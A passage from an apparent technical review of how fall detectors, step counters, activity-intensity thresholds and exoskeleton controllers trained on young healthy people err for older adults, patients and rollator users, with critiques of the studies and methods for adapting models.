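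Palmerini and colleagues measured false alarms more directly. They trained and tested several models on the 143 real falls, from 40 people, and 180 hours of ordinary activity from 15 people. Their best method was a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that best separates falls from ordinary activity. They could make it more or less sensitive by changing its alarm threshold.

| Falls detected | False alarms per hour | Average time between false alarms |
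| --- | --- | --- |
| 54% | 0.06 | About 17 hours |
| 64% | 0.11 | About 9 hours |
| 81% | 0.56 | Just under 2 hours |
| 94% | 2.78 | About 22 minutes |

Palmerini and colleagues consider one false alarm every two hours unacceptable, so real falls are hard to detect even for a model trained on other real falls. They also tested a threshold algorithm that had detected 80% of real falls in its developers' study. It detected only 30% of the real falls in Palmerini's study, so an algorithm that works on one set of real falls can fail on another.

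### Studies in which detectors transferred well

Several detectors trained on acted falls have detected most of the real falls they were tested on. Aziz and colleagues trained a support vector machine on 210 acted falls by ten young adults, along with everyday activities and near-falls in which the volunteers regained their balance. Yu, Jang and Xiong used a deep network trained on KFall. The network has to recognise a fall before the person hits the ground, so that a worn airbag has time to inflate.

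In *Support Vector Machine Classifiers Show High Generalizability in Automatic Fall Detection*, Alizadeh, Bogdan and colleagues (2021) trained their models on data from SisFall's young volunteers. In *TinyFallNet*, Koo, Yu and colleagues (2023) also used KFall, but with a smaller network that might eventually run on a wearable device.

| Study | Real falls detected | Test for false alarms | Result |
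| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aziz and colleagues | 8 of 10 | 386 hours of older people's daily life | 36 false alarms |
| Yu, Jang and Xiong | 14 of 15 | The recordings before the same 15 falls | False alarms in 4 of 15 |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | At least 14 of 15 | The four seconds before each fall | 6% of windows wrong |
| Koo and colleagues | 12 of 15 | 640 activities by ten older people | False alarms in 78 |

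These sensitivities are much higher than most of those Aderinola and colleagues found, but they rest on very few falls. If each fall is an independent test, the 95% confidence interval is 44% to 97% for detecting 8 out of 10 falls, and 68% to almost 100% for 14 out of 15. The true uncertainty is greater because some people fell more than once. Nine of Aziz and colleagues' ten falls came from patients with progressive supranuclear palsy, and both falls that the detector missed came from one of those patients.

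The other three studies aren't independent confirmations either. Yu, Jang and Xiong tested their models on the same 15 falls by eight people as Koo and colleagues, and Alizadeh and colleagues apparently did too. If those falls happened to be easy to detect, that would have improved the results of all three studies.

The tests for false alarms vary even more. Alizadeh and colleagues used only about a minute of movement in total. If 6% of all 2.5-second windows set off a false alarm, there would be 86 an hour. A minute of movement is too little to establish the real rate, which could be much lower because people spend much of the day sitting still and may already be unsteady just before a fall.

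Yu, Jang and Xiong's network had a specificity of 99% on new young volunteers but 73% on the real recordings. Many of the real recordings lacked rotation data, so the researchers had to retrain the network without it. The missing data, the different people and the different falls could each have contributed to the drop.

The choice of model also affects how well a detector transfers from acted to real falls. Alizadeh and colleagues tested three types of model, which performed about equally well on SisFall, with specificities of 96 to 97%. On the real recordings, the support vector machine's specificity was 94%, but the specificity of the random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, fell to 27%. The third type detected only 76% of the real falls.

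*A Feature Engineering Method for Smartphone-Based Fall Detection* (Guo and Nakayama, 2025) reports even better transfer. Guo and Nakayama trained their model on acted falls by people aged 18 to 60 and report a sensitivity of 95.35% and a specificity of about 98% on the 22 released FARSEEING falls. The sensitivity can't be the simple share of those falls detected, because no whole number out of 22 gives exactly 95.35%.

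Good transfer therefore seems possible for some methods and some falls. But Aderinola and colleagues' test is the better guide to what an ordinary model trained on acted falls will miss, because it has ten times as many real falls as any of the four in the table and processes each recording continuously, as a real device would. However, it covers only one set of acted falls and uses only the total acceleration, so a better set or more detailed signals might still help.

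### Separating age from acting

When a detector trained on young actors misses an older person's fall, the cause could be the wearer's age, a disease, the difference between acted and real falls, or just that the wearer wasn't in the training data. Islam, Al-Hammouri and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Biomechanical and Spatio-Temporal Features for Fall Prediction*, trained a model to predict falls from video. Its F1 score was about 0.89 for people in its training data and 0.35 for new people. All the falls were acted, so the drop shows how badly the model handled unfamiliar people, although the paper discusses it as a gap between simulation and reality.

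Every fall in the SisFall comparison is acted. Sucerquia and colleagues set thresholds using data from the young volunteers, then applied them to the older group. The table shows three of the five movement measures they tested.

| Measure of movement | Sensitivity, young | Sensitivity, older | Specificity, young | Specificity, older |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Horizontal acceleration | 94% | 77% | 96% | 98% |
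| Variation in horizontal acceleration | 96% | 85% | 96% | 98% |
| Variation in total acceleration | 98% | 88% | 81% | 96% |

Sensitivity dropped by 10 to 17 points for these measures, and by 30 points for the worst of the five. The difference between acted and real falls can't explain this drop, since the older group's falls were also acted, on mats. But the judo expert performed all 75 of those falls, and his skill at cushioning a fall may have affected the results more than his age did.

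Thresholds set on the older group instead were about 9 to 17% lower, which suggests that the older people moved less forcefully. The lower thresholds improved these simple detectors' accuracy on that group by only 0.4 to 3 percentage points.

The specificity figures come from 15 older people, so they are more informative about age. They suggest that thresholds set on young people cause fewer false alarms in older people, as expected if older people move more gently. But the comparison is somewhat unfair because the older group skipped jumping, stumbling, fast stair climbing and lying down quickly.

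By contrast, Koo and colleagues found that their network, trained on young men, raised false alarms in 12% of the older participants' activities. The rate was 3% for young men it hadn't been trained on, though that version of the network also had rotation data. Walking up and down stairs accounted for 30 of the 78 false alarms, and sitting down on the ground for another ten. One participant set off the alarm in all ten walking trials and didn't perform several of the other tasks, which suggests limited mobility.

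Nobody was falling in this part of the test, so these false alarms don't come from acted falls being unrealistic. Older people may lower themselves less steadily, and a network that has to detect falls before the impact could misclassify this as the start of one. A threshold on the strength of a movement would be less likely to produce this error.

Koo and colleagues reduced the false alarms to 2% by requiring three consecutive windows to look like a fall and checking the signal more often. The revised detector also caught 13 of the 15 real falls instead of 12. But they made these changes after seeing the results on the older participants, so the new figures are probably too optimistic.

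Aziz and colleagues' detector raised no false alarms in 28.6 hours of young adults' daily life. It raised 0.05 an hour in care-home residents and 0.15 in the hospital patients. At the residents' rate, it would still have about a one in four chance of raising none in 28.6 hours, so the difference between the young adults and the residents may be luck. The chance would be about 1% at the patients' rate, which suggests a real difference, but the patients also wore a different make of sensor, and a few of them produced most of the alarms.

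To separate age from acting, researchers would need all four combinations of young and older people with acted and real falls.

| | Acted falls | Real falls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Young adults | Thousands, in several datasets | None in these studies |
| Older adults | 75, all by one judo expert | FARSEEING, with many patients |

None of these studies has separated the effect of age from that of acting. Aderinola and colleagues compared acted falls in one dataset with real falls in another, but the people, their health, the sensors and the types of fall also differed. Recording real falls by healthy young people, perhaps during sport, would help to separate the two effects. Researchers could also trip young and older people without warning on a treadmill while a harness holds them. Both groups would then really lose their balance, but the harness would prevent the impact that most detectors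 rely on.

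## Activity trackers in daily use

Activity trackers may be the human-motion models that people use most. Fitbit alone sold about 21 million in 2015, according to *Step Counting* (Bassett, Toth and colleagues, 2016). Trackers count steps, and many also estimate how hard the wearer is exercising.

Manufacturers rarely publish the recordings they used to develop these functions. Larsen, Korfitsen and colleagues (2020), in *Criterion validity for step counting in four consumer-grade physical activity monitors*, note that outsiders can't see or change how a consumer device detects a step. Hogue, Khoury and colleagues (2026), in *Advancement in wrist worn physical activity trackers*, say that companies develop and test many of their algorithms mainly on healthy users. To find out for whom a tracker is inaccurate, other researchers have to count people's steps by hand or on video and compare those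 counts with the tracker's.

### How a step counter works

Older pedometers clip to the waistband and contain a small lever on a spring. The body moves up and down with each step, which moves the lever and closes an electrical circuit. In Yamax pedometers, a vertical acceleration above 0.35 g counts as a step. Newer devices use an accelerometer and software, which typically combines some of these rules:

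1. Look for peaks in the acceleration, or for points where it crosses zero.
2. Ignore peaks below a threshold.
3. Ignore a peak that comes too soon after the last one, so that one step doesn't count twice.
4. Start counting only after a few seconds of regular, rhythmic movement.

These rules remove false steps but can also remove real ones. Slow or shuffling steps may be too soft to cross the threshold, and uneven steps may not be regular enough to count. Some Omron pedometers ignore any walk shorter than four seconds. Bassett and colleagues report that the most common walk in daily life is four steps long. At 110 steps a minute, that takes about two seconds.

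A spring-lever pedometer also has to hang upright. If the wearer's abdomen tilts it by 30°, it picks up only about 87% of the vertical movement (the cosine of 30°). A step that peaks at 0.40 g then registers as 0.346 g, which is just too weak for the pedometer to count.

A wrist device counts steps partly from the swing of the arm. It can miss steps when the wearer's hand stays still on a pram or walker, and add false ones when they fold laundry or brush their teeth.

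A tracker's settings also affect its step count. Bassett and colleagues describe a study in which people wore research accelerometers called ActiGraphs in daily life. The waist device recorded 6,743 steps a day with its standard filter and 13,029 with a more sensitive one. The wrist device recorded 9,301 and 15,493, respectively.

### Slow walking

Hogue and colleagues reviewed 47 studies and found that wrist trackers' step-count errors reached 25% before 2017 but are now commonly below 5% in steady walking. The trend is approximate, since some of the review's "wrist-worn" examples, such as the Fitbit Zip, are clip-on devices. The review also excluded hospital patients, and most of its studies tested healthy adults in laboratories.

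In *A catalog of validity indices for step counting wearable technologies* (2022), Mora-Gonzalez, Gould and colleagues tested 21 devices on 258 adults aged 21 to 85. The participants walked on a treadmill while a researcher counted their steps. The table gives the average size of the error as a share of the true count.

| Where people wore the device | Slow (0.8–3.2 km/h) | Normal (4.0–6.4 km/h) |
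| --- | --- | --- |
| Ankle | 5% | 1% |
| Thigh | 12% | 1% |
| Waist | 49% | 3% |
| Wrist | 41% | 15% |

An ActiGraph with an error of 52% raises the error figure for wrist-worn devices at normal speeds. Several consumer watches, including the Apple Watch Series 1, had errors of 4% or less at those speeds.

The pace labelled "slow" in this table is ordinary for many older people and patients. Larsen and colleagues' participants, whose average age was 81, chose to walk at 2.6 km/h. Tazawa and colleagues' hip patients walked at about 2.4 km/h.

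Age seems to affect tracker accuracy less than speed does. At slow speeds, the average error was 43% in people over 60 and 37% in those aged 21 to 40, but some of the devices differed between the groups. *Accuracy of uploadable pedometers in laboratory, overground, and free-living conditions* (2012) compared age groups wearing the same two pedometers at 3.2 km/h. One pedometer missed 6.6% of steps in people under 50 and 12.6% in people aged 50 to 80, while the other was accurate in both groups.

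An accurate average can also hide large individual errors. In *Why your smartwatch may be misleading your doctor*, Özel, Yakşi and colleagues (2026) tested an Apple Watch Series 8 and a waist-worn Omron pedometer on 42 adults aged 51 to 80. At 1.6 km/h, the watch missed 16% of steps and the Omron missed 45%. At 3.2 km/h, the watch's average error was only 0.1%, but its individual readings ranged from 0 to 595 steps, while the true counts ranged from 185 to 303.

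Steps can be even harder to count in patients with an abnormal gait. *Using Commercial Activity Monitors to Measure Gait in Patients with Suspected iNPH* (2015) tested four trackers on 17 patients who may have had normal-pressure hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain that impairs walking. The Fitbit Ultra's counts explained 57% of the variation in the true number of steps, while those of the other three trackers each explained less than 15%.

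Trackers worn on the leg give more encouraging results after stroke. In *The Accuracy of Commercially Available Fitness Trackers in Patients after Stroke* (2022), the step count was 98.6% accurate on the stronger leg and had an error of 4.9% on the weaker one.

Earlier reviews disagree on whether activity trackers overcount or undercount steps at low speeds. *Can consumer wearables support outpatient health monitoring* (2026) cites one that found overcounting below 1 metre a second and another in which the Fitbit One recorded no steps at 0.3 to 0.5 metres a second.

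### Walking aids

Larsen and colleagues had 103 older adults walk for six minutes at their own pace while two physiotherapists counted their steps. Thirty-six of the adults used their own rollators. Özel and colleagues lent a rolling walker to people who didn't normally use one. The table gives average errors, with a minus sign for missed steps.

| Device | Walking without a rollator or walker | Walking with one |
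| --- | --- | --- |
| Garmin Vivofit 3, wrist (Larsen) | −5% to −7% | −88% to −89% |
| Garmin Vivofit 3, hip (Larsen) | −3% to −4% | −10% to −21% |
| Apple Watch Series 8, wrist (Özel) | +2% | −36% |
| Omron Walking Style IV, waist (Özel) | +4% | +4% |

The ranges cover the left and right sides of the body. The Garmin's true wrist error may differ from the table's figure because 29 of its wrist readings are missing, 27 of them from rollator users. Larsen and colleagues attribute the missing data to technical problems. If most of the lost readings came from devices that had recorded almost nothing, the true error would be larger.

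The Apple Watch may have done better because it is newer, but the volunteers also walked differently from people who regularly use a walker. They took 626 steps in six minutes with the walker and 622 without it, so the walker hardly changed their step rate. Someone who needs a walker would probably take slower, softer steps, and the Omron might miss many of them, as it did at 1.6 km/h on the treadmill.

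In *Non-equivalent, but still valid* (2023), a study of people with multiple sclerosis, a wrist-worn Fitbit counted no steps for two participants who used rollators.

Findings on canes and crutches are mixed. Walking sticks had no apparent effect in the multiple sclerosis study, but in Özel and colleagues' study the Apple Watch missed 9.5% of steps when people walked with a forearm crutch. *Accuracy of consumer-level and research-grade activity trackers in ambulatory settings* (2019) cites a study in which the Jawbone UP was inaccurate for cane users but worked for other older adults with impaired walking. Accuracy may depend on whether the tracker is worn on the arm that holds the cane.

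### Obesity and pregnancy

Spring-lever pedometers undercount steps in people with obesity, partly because the device tilts. Accelerometers have largely solved this problem. *Step Detection Accuracy and Energy Expenditure Estimation at Different Speeds* (2022) compared three research devices with video in 48 overweight or obese adults. All three were accurate above 4 km/h, much as in people of normal weight, but one of them, an ActiGraph, had an error of 31.5% at 3 km/h and 88.7% at 1.5 km/h.

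Kinnunen, Tennant and colleagues (2011), in *Agreement between pedometer and accelerometer in measuring physical activity*, describe a treadmill test of 30 pregnant women in which monitors undercounted at slow speeds. Tilt did not predict the error, though pregnancy might be expected to tilt a waist device too.

Ehrlich, Maples and colleagues (2021), in *Using a consumer-based wearable activity tracker for physical activity goal setting*, tested a wrist-worn Fitbit Charge 3 on 15 women in the third trimester who had gestational diabetes. Ten of them walked 200 metres at their own pace, and the Fitbit missed 7.1% of their steps. When all 15 walked to a metronome, the average error was 4.2% at 84 beats a minute. At 67 beats it rose to 16%, mostly because the Fitbit counted steps that the women hadn't taken.

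Trackers were much less accurate in pregnant women's daily lives. In *STEP-COUNT ACCURACY OF PHYSICAL ACTIVITY MONITORS DURING PREGNANCY IN FREE-LIVING CONDITIONS*, Dahmen, Connolly and Montoye (2017) found that four monitors recorded only 52 to 70% of steps. Accuracy did not differ significantly between trimesters, which suggests that the setting mattered more than the stage of pregnancy. Neither study reports results for women who weren't pregnant, so they can't show how much of the error comes from pregnancy.

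### Daily life and changing devices

Trackers easily recognise steady walking on a treadmill or along a corridor, but daily life includes short walks, turns, housework and pushing things. *Between-Monitor Differences in Step Counts Are Related to Body Size* (2011) found that step counts differed much more between devices over seven days of ordinary life than in a 540-metre walking test. *Comparison of step-count outcomes across seven different activity trackers* (2024) cites an experiment in which 13 devices worn by the same people at the same time differed by about 2,500 steps a day.

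*Accuracy of Fitbit Devices* (2018) reviewed 20 comparisons of Fitbits against a reference in daily life. The Fitbit was within 10% of the reference in 11, too low in six and too high in three. The comparisons came from 13 studies, only two of which involved older adults with limited mobility.

Some newer watches count steps well in healthy people. *Apple Watch 6 vs. Galaxy Watch 4* (2024) followed 104 healthy adults for a day and found errors of 6.4% for the Apple Watch and 10.5% for the Galaxy Watch. The reference was a thigh sensor, because it is hard to count a person's steps by hand all day. Thigh sensors are less reliable for slow walkers, as Mora-Gonzalez and colleagues' thigh figures show.

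A published measurement error applies only to the device and software version tested. Özel and colleagues finished recording in June 2024 and published in April 2026, and a company can release several updates in that time. Updates can also disrupt a study. In April 2018, a new version of the Misfit app stopped some of Larsen and colleagues' trackers from synchronising, and the researchers had to drop two of their four trackers.

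### Thresholds for effort

Health researchers often want to know how hard people exercise as well as how many steps they take. Software can convert an accelerometer's readings into "counts", which rise with acceleration. Researchers then class each minute with a count above a threshold as at least moderate activity.

To set the threshold, researchers measure volunteers' oxygen use during exercise and find the count that corresponds to 3 METs. One MET is the energy a person uses at rest, usually taken to be 3.5 millilitres of oxygen per kilogram of body mass per minute. The widely used Freedson thresholds come from healthy men and women with average ages of about 25 and 23, according to *The Physical Activity Assessment of Adults With Type 2 Diabetes*. In the studies that paper reviews, participants' average ages ranged from 50 to almost 80.

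Barnett, van den Hoek and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring moderate-intensity walking in older adults using the ActiGraph accelerometer*, point out that older people use less energy at rest, so they reach three times their own resting level at a lower energy use. Fitness also tends to decline with age. *Estimating relative intensity using individualized accelerometer cutpoints* describes an alternative definition, in which moderate effort starts 40% of the way from rest to a person's maximum. That is 1 + 0.4 × 9 = 4.6 METs for someone with a maximum of 10 METs, and 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.6 METs for someone with a maximum of 5. A walk at 2.8 METs is therefore moderate exercise for the second person, but a fixed threshold of 3 METs would class it as light.

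*The Objective Physical Activity and Cardiovascular Disease Health in Older Women* reports a threshold for moderate activity of 1,320 counts a minute, based on tests on women aged 60 to 91. A common threshold is 1,952. If a woman walks for 30 minutes on five days a week at 1,600 counts a minute, her walks count as 150 minutes of moderate activity under the lower threshold and none under the higher one.

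The choice can change how active a whole population appears. Aspvik, Viken and colleagues (2016), in *Are Older Adults Physically Active Enough*, recorded 1,219 Norwegians aged 70 to 77 for a week and calculated how many did the recommended 150 minutes of activity.

| Group | Fixed threshold | Thresholds adjusted for age group's fitness and sex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 29% | 71% |
| Men | 30% | 62% |
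| Women | 28% | 80% |
| Least fit | 14% | 52% |
| Fittest | 47% | 88% |

Men and women look equally active with the fixed threshold, but women look more active with the adjusted ones. However, the fixed threshold uses only vertical movement, while the adjusted ones use movement in all three directions, which gave about twice as many counts on average. So the study can't show how much of the difference comes from adjusting for fitness.

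A model trained on older people could replace the thresholds, but it would make errors too. In *The Effect of Sensor Placement and Number on Physical Activity Recognition*, Davoudi, Mardini and colleagues (2021) measured the energy use of 93 adults with an average age of 72 during everyday activities. With one sensor on the hip or thigh, their model's typical error was 0.91 METs, which is large when the aim is to tell 2.5 METs from 3.5. The study excluded people who used walkers.

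### When equal activity looks unequal

Suppose two groups of older people each take 5,000 steps a day and wear a wrist tracker that misses 6% of steps without a rollator and 88% with one. Larsen and colleagues found similar rates for the Garmin.

| | Never use a rollator | Use a rollator for most walking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steps without a rollator | 5,000 | 1,500 |
| Steps with a rollator | 0 | 3,500 |
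| **Recorded steps** | **4,700** | **1,410 + 420 = 1,830** |

The tracker shows a difference of 2,870 steps a day where there is none. People who need rollators are also more likely to be ill. A study that linked step counts to later hospital admissions could therefore find that people with low counts were admitted more often, even if walking had no effect on their health. Researchers could correct for this only if they had recorded who used a rollator and how often.

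The same error could reverse the result of a trial. If someone who walks 2,000 steps a day unaided gets a rollator and then walks 4,000 steps a day with it, the tracker's count falls from 1,880 to 480, a drop of about three quarters, even though the person's walking has doubled.

Fixed effort thresholds classify some of older people's moderate exercise as light, so researchers may credit light activity with health benefits that came from moderate exercise.

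## Experiments that try to close the gap

Correcting a tracker's errors afterwards requires information researchers rarely have, such as how often each person used a rollator. It would be better to have a model that works for rollator users, but the most direct way to build one, recording many rollator users, is slow and expensive. Engineers have therefore looked for ways to use a few seconds of a new user's data, healthy people who imitate a disability, or simulated bodies instead.

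### Adapting a model without labels

A device records its wearer anyway, so unlabelled data from the target group cost little. *Domain Adaptation for Inertial Measurement Unit-based Human Activity Recognition*, a survey of such methods, describes several ways to use them. One is to train a network to minimise a total of two terms:

Total = error on labelled source recordings + λ × distance between source and target features

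The features are numbers that the network calculates from the signal before predicting the activity, and λ sets the weight of the distance. Training then favours features that have similar values in both groups but still separate the activities. Another method replaces the distance with a second network that predicts which group each recording came from, and trains the first network to make those predictions less accurate.

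Matching two groups' features can introduce errors if the groups spend their time differently. Suppose young volunteers walk for half of their recordings and care-home residents for a tenth of theirs. Forcing the two sets of features to match overall could make some of the residents' sitting look like walking.

A model can also label the new recordings itself and then train on those labels, known as pseudo-labels. This can help when most of the labels are right. But if the model labels a frail person's walking as standing, training on that label reinforces the mistake.

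The simplest method changes only how the network scales its features. Many networks subtract a feature's average μ from each value x and divide by its standard deviation σ, giving (x − μ)/σ. Normally μ and σ come from the training group. Suppose a feature reflecting movement strength has an average of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2 in that group, but 0.6 and 0.1 in a new user. With the training group's μ and σ, a value of 0.7 from this user becomes −1.5, which looks very weak. With the user's own μ and σ, it becomes +1, slightly stronger than usual for that person.

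Fan, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this method in *Multi-joint and multi-planar lower-limb moment prediction from four inertial measurement units*. Their network estimated five hip, knee and ankle moments from sensors on the pelvis and right leg. For each person left out of training, they recalculated the averages and standard deviations from ten seconds of level walking and kept everything else fixed. Average R² across level walking and stairs rose from 0.727 to 0.759 (95% confidence interval for the gain: 0.015 to 0.058). Its standard deviation between people fell from 0.049 to 0.032, so the people with the worst estimates probably gained the most.

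All 14 participants were healthy, with an average age of 25. The gain therefore shows that the method can reduce ordinary differences between young, healthy people, but doesn't show that it can close the gap with older people or patients. Each person did the adaptation walk and the test in the same session, so some of the gain may come from correcting for how the sensors were positioned that day. In a separate experiment, the team trained and tested the network within a public dataset of 22 people, which didn't test transfer between the two datasets.

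Rescaling could even cause errors in patients whose movements are weak because their muscles produce little force. Putting those movements on a personal scale may make them look normal, and the network may then overestimate the moment. Fan and colleagues' typical error for one peak in the sideways knee moment was 0.079 Nm per kilogram, about two thirds of the difference an earlier study found between mild and severe knee osteoarthritis.

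### Tuning a model to one person

A few minutes of labelled data can teach a model what a user's signals mean. Engineers usually fine-tune a network already trained on data from many people. They often change only the last layer, because the earlier layers encode general patterns of movement that so little data could easily distort.

The work needed to tune a model to one person depends on the labels. For activity recognition, the user or a carer can supply them, and some systems request labels only for the windows where their predictions are least certain. Labels for joint moments require a visit to a laboratory with force plates. Weigend and colleagues' network, pretrained on healthy walkers, needed no training labels from the test person because it learned from three other stroke survivors, but this tuned it to a group rather than an individual.

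Scores in Burzer and colleagues' benchmark fell by a median of 15 points on new people, which suggests how much personal data might help. The gain would probably be smaller for a device worn for months, because much of what identified a walker in Koffman and colleagues' data was specific to the day. A fair test would be to tune the model on a person's data from one day and measure its errors on their data from another.

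### Updating the model during use

An exoskeleton can keep learning as its wearer walks. In *Online Adaptation Framework Enables Personalization of Exoskeleton Assistance During Locomotion*, Kang, Molinaro and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to people who had had a stroke. Their system adapted its estimate of gait phase, the percentage of the gait cycle the wearer has completed. The controller uses this estimate to time its push. But Song and Kang (2026) wrote in *Continual Online Personalization of Exoskeleton Control via Gait Feature-Aware Experience Replay* that such systems had been limited to one task at a time.

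With several tasks, a network can lose what it learned about one while it adapts to another, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Song and Kang's hip exoskeleton deals with this as follows:

1. At every third heel strike, it takes the last two gait cycles of hip angles.
2. Force plates in the treadmill show when each heel landed, which gives the correct phase at every moment in those cycles.
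3. The system adds up to four stored examples of earlier walking, choosing those on which its current errors are largest.
4. It updates the network's last layer using the new and old examples together.

It stores examples in a grid arranged by stride duration and the pattern of hip movement. A new example replaces an old one only if both fall in the same cell, so a long walk at one speed doesn't erase the examples of other kinds of walking.

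Nine able-bodied people walked at different speeds and slopes, then spent five minutes on a single task before returning to the others. On their return, the system's typical error in estimating gait phase was 8.0% of the gait cycle when it had updated without old examples and 4.9% when it had updated with them. In a 1.1-second cycle, those errors are 88 and 54 milliseconds.

The grid itself may not matter much. In a further test on three people, keeping a random selection of old examples reduced the phase error by 59%, compared with 54% for the grid. The grid had a clear advantage only when the researchers extended the walk to three hours by replaying recordings on a computer. They didn't test a network that never updated, so the 39% is the benefit of remembering old tasks, not of learning during use. A home device would have no force plates, so it would need another source of labels, such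 as pressure-sensing insoles.

### What a knee brace can stand for

Song and Kang's participants imitated the gait of someone with one-sided weakness after a stroke. A brace stiffened the right knee, and a metronome cued them to land the right foot 75% of the way through the left foot's gait cycle instead of about halfway. In three people the researchers measured in detail, one leg's swing phase lasted 1.74 times as long as the other's, similar to published values for stroke survivors.

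Suddenly giving uneven strides to a network that had learned from normal walking is a reasonable test of the engineering. It let the researchers check whether the network adapted quickly and remembered earlier tasks, without putting a patient at risk of a fall.

But the brace doesn't weaken any muscles, and the wearer's brain still controls both legs normally. The metronome keeps the rhythm steady, while a stroke survivor's steps may vary and get worse with fatigue. Every participant had the same stiff knee on the same side, whereas the 49 patients in an earlier study of one-sided paralysis walked in five distinct patterns. Song and Kang acknowledge that their imitation may not capture the impairment and variability of real patients. *Assist-as-needed Hip Exoskeleton Control for Gait Asymmetry Correction via Human-in-the-loop Optimization* (2025) has the same limitation, since it tested a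 controller meant for stroke patients on healthy people with an artificial impairment.

### Weakening or resizing a simulated body

In a muscle-driven simulation, virtual muscles pull on rigid segments that represent the bones. A control program sets how strongly each muscle activates, and a physics engine calculates the resulting movement. The program learns by trial and error, receiving a higher score for walking at the right speed, for example, and a lower one for falling or wasting energy.

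Researchers can weaken a simulated body by limiting the force its muscles can produce. They can also resize it, but they have to adjust its mass and strength along with its length. If every length grows by 10%, mass grows by about 33% (1.1³), but muscle strength, which depends on cross-section, grows by only about 21% (1.1²). To represent obesity, they would add mass without lengthening the bones. Virtual sensors on the body could then produce unlimited training recordings.

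Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Musculoskeletal Motion Imitation for Learning Joint-Agnostic Exoskeleton Controllers*, first trained a simulated body with 90 muscles to copy about two minutes of walking and running by one healthy person. They then limited either the calf muscles or the muscles that lift the thigh, on one side only, to 5% of their normal activation, and trained the weakened body and a virtual exoskeleton to walk together.

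| Who or what walked | Exoskeleton | Change in energy use | Compared with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated healthy body | Hip | −1.5% | No exoskeleton |
| Simulated body, weak calf | Ankle | −2.0% to −10.5% | No exoskeleton |
| Simulated body, weak thigh lifters | Hip | −8.4% to −13.4% | No exoskeleton |
| Three healthy men | Hip | −6.9% (SD 6.4) | Exoskeleton worn but switched off |

The ranges cover three walking speeds. In the weakened bodies, the exoskeleton also made the two legs move more alike. The average difference between the legs' joint angles fell from 6.0° to 3.7° with the weak calf and from 7.4° to 3.6° with the weak thigh lifters.

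No person with weak muscles took part, so all the evidence about impaired gait comes from the simulation. The men carried the 4-kilogram device in both conditions, so their result isn't directly comparable with the simulated ones and doesn't show that they used less energy than they would have without an exoskeleton.

Choi and colleagues say they wanted to generate suitable assistance, not to reproduce how patients walk. They rewarded even the weakened body for copying healthy gait, so its movements would be questionable training data for a model that has to recognise patients' walking.

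Simulated sensor signals can also differ from real ones. *Learning Hip Exoskeleton Control Policy via Predictive Neuromusculoskeletal Simulation* (Park, Song and Kang, 2026) compared a virtual thigh sensor with a real one on a person walking at the same speed. The two signals had a correlation of 0.55 for rotation about the main axis of leg swing, and slightly negative correlations for the other two axes. The team used only the main axis, and the real exoskeleton's pattern of assistance matched the simulated pattern fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.82. An activity recogniser trained on all three simulated axes might work less well on real signals.

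### Synthetic signals from people over 80

Synthetic data can also be made from real recordings. In *Synthetic Data-Guided Feature Selection for Robust Activity Recognition in Older Adults*, Que, van Dartel and colleagues (2026) wanted to monitor people recovering from a hip fracture. They recorded 24 healthy people aged 80 or over in a simulated home, with accelerometers on the thigh and lower back. To make a synthetic example of walking, they took a short segment from each person, stretched or compressed the signals in time until they lined up, and averaged them.

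The researchers used these averages only to choose six features that separated the activities well. They then trained and tested the classifier on the real recordings, leaving out one person at a time. A comparison model used three features chosen from real data. The table gives average F1 scores.

| Activity | Features chosen from real data | Features chosen from synthetic data |
| --- | --- | --- |
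| Walking | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Standing | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Sitting | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Lying | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Changing posture | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The improvement may not come from the synthetic data. The comparison model used a quarter of the real recordings to choose features, which left fewer for training its classifier. The synthetic signals were also based on all 24 people, including whoever was held out for testing, which gave the model that used them a small unfair advantage.

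Averaging also hides the people whose movements a model is most likely to misclassify. If 23 people's steps have a strength of 1.0 and one person's have a strength of 0.2, the average is 0.97. One participant walked with unusually soft steps, and the model that used synthetic data labelled about 70% of that person's walking as standing. Que and colleagues expect similar problems in hip-fracture patients, none of whom took part. The study's healthy participants took 2.2 seconds on average to stand up, while people recovering from a hip fracture took about 5.4 seconds in an earlier study.

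A few minutes of data might be enough to tune a model to someone's walk, but not to rare movements. In these recordings, a 75-minute session typically gave only one or two windows, each two seconds long, of a person getting up from lying down.

### When more people help and when they don't

The evidence for recording the target group is more direct. In Ustad and colleagues' study, adding older adults to the training data raised the recognition of walking from 77% to 93% among five people who used walking aids. In *Real-Time Gait Intention Recognition for Active Control of Unilateral Knee Exoskeleton* (2024), Zhang, Cai and colleagues trained a network on data from both healthy people and stroke patients, then tested the device with three stroke patients. Tests on three or five people are too small to establish how well a method works, but they can reveal problems that tests on healthy volunteers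 wearing braces can't.

Pooling everyone's data can still harm a group under concept shift. In the earlier example, when the back sensor recorded little movement, young people were standing 95% of the time and frail people were walking 60% of the time. A model that can't tell the groups apart has to give both the same label for that reading.

| Model | Error, young | Error, frail |
| --- | --- | --- |
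| One model that labels little movement as standing | 5% | 60% |
| One model that labels it as walking | 95% | 40% |
| A separate model for each group | 5% | 40% |

Suppose the training data contains Y such windows from young people and F from frail people. A single model labels them as walking only if 0.05Y + 0.60F is more than 0.95Y + 0.40F, which means F must be more than 4.5 times Y. Adding a few frail people to a large young dataset would not change the label, and adding enough to change it would make the model mislabel 95% of these windows from young people. Separate models for young and frail people would avoid this, as would a single model that took walker use as an input.

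One drawback of separate models is that each learns from fewer people. Someone also has to assign every user to a group, and people's needs change as they recover or become frailer. Combined training did better on average in the studies by Toyoshima and colleagues and by Allahbakhshi and colleagues, but it also used more people, so neither study shows which design is better for a given number of volunteers.

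When a group is small, tuning a general model to that group is a sensible compromise. Researchers could test this by comparing the tuned model with the general model and a model trained only on that group, using the same total number of people to train each and the same new people to test them.

### A recruitment plan

Suppose a company wants to use an activity recogniser trained on young adults to measure walking in people aged 75 and over, at home and in care homes. The sensors go on the thigh and lower back. Age alone is a poor guide to how these people move, so the company plans to group them by walking speed and walking aid.

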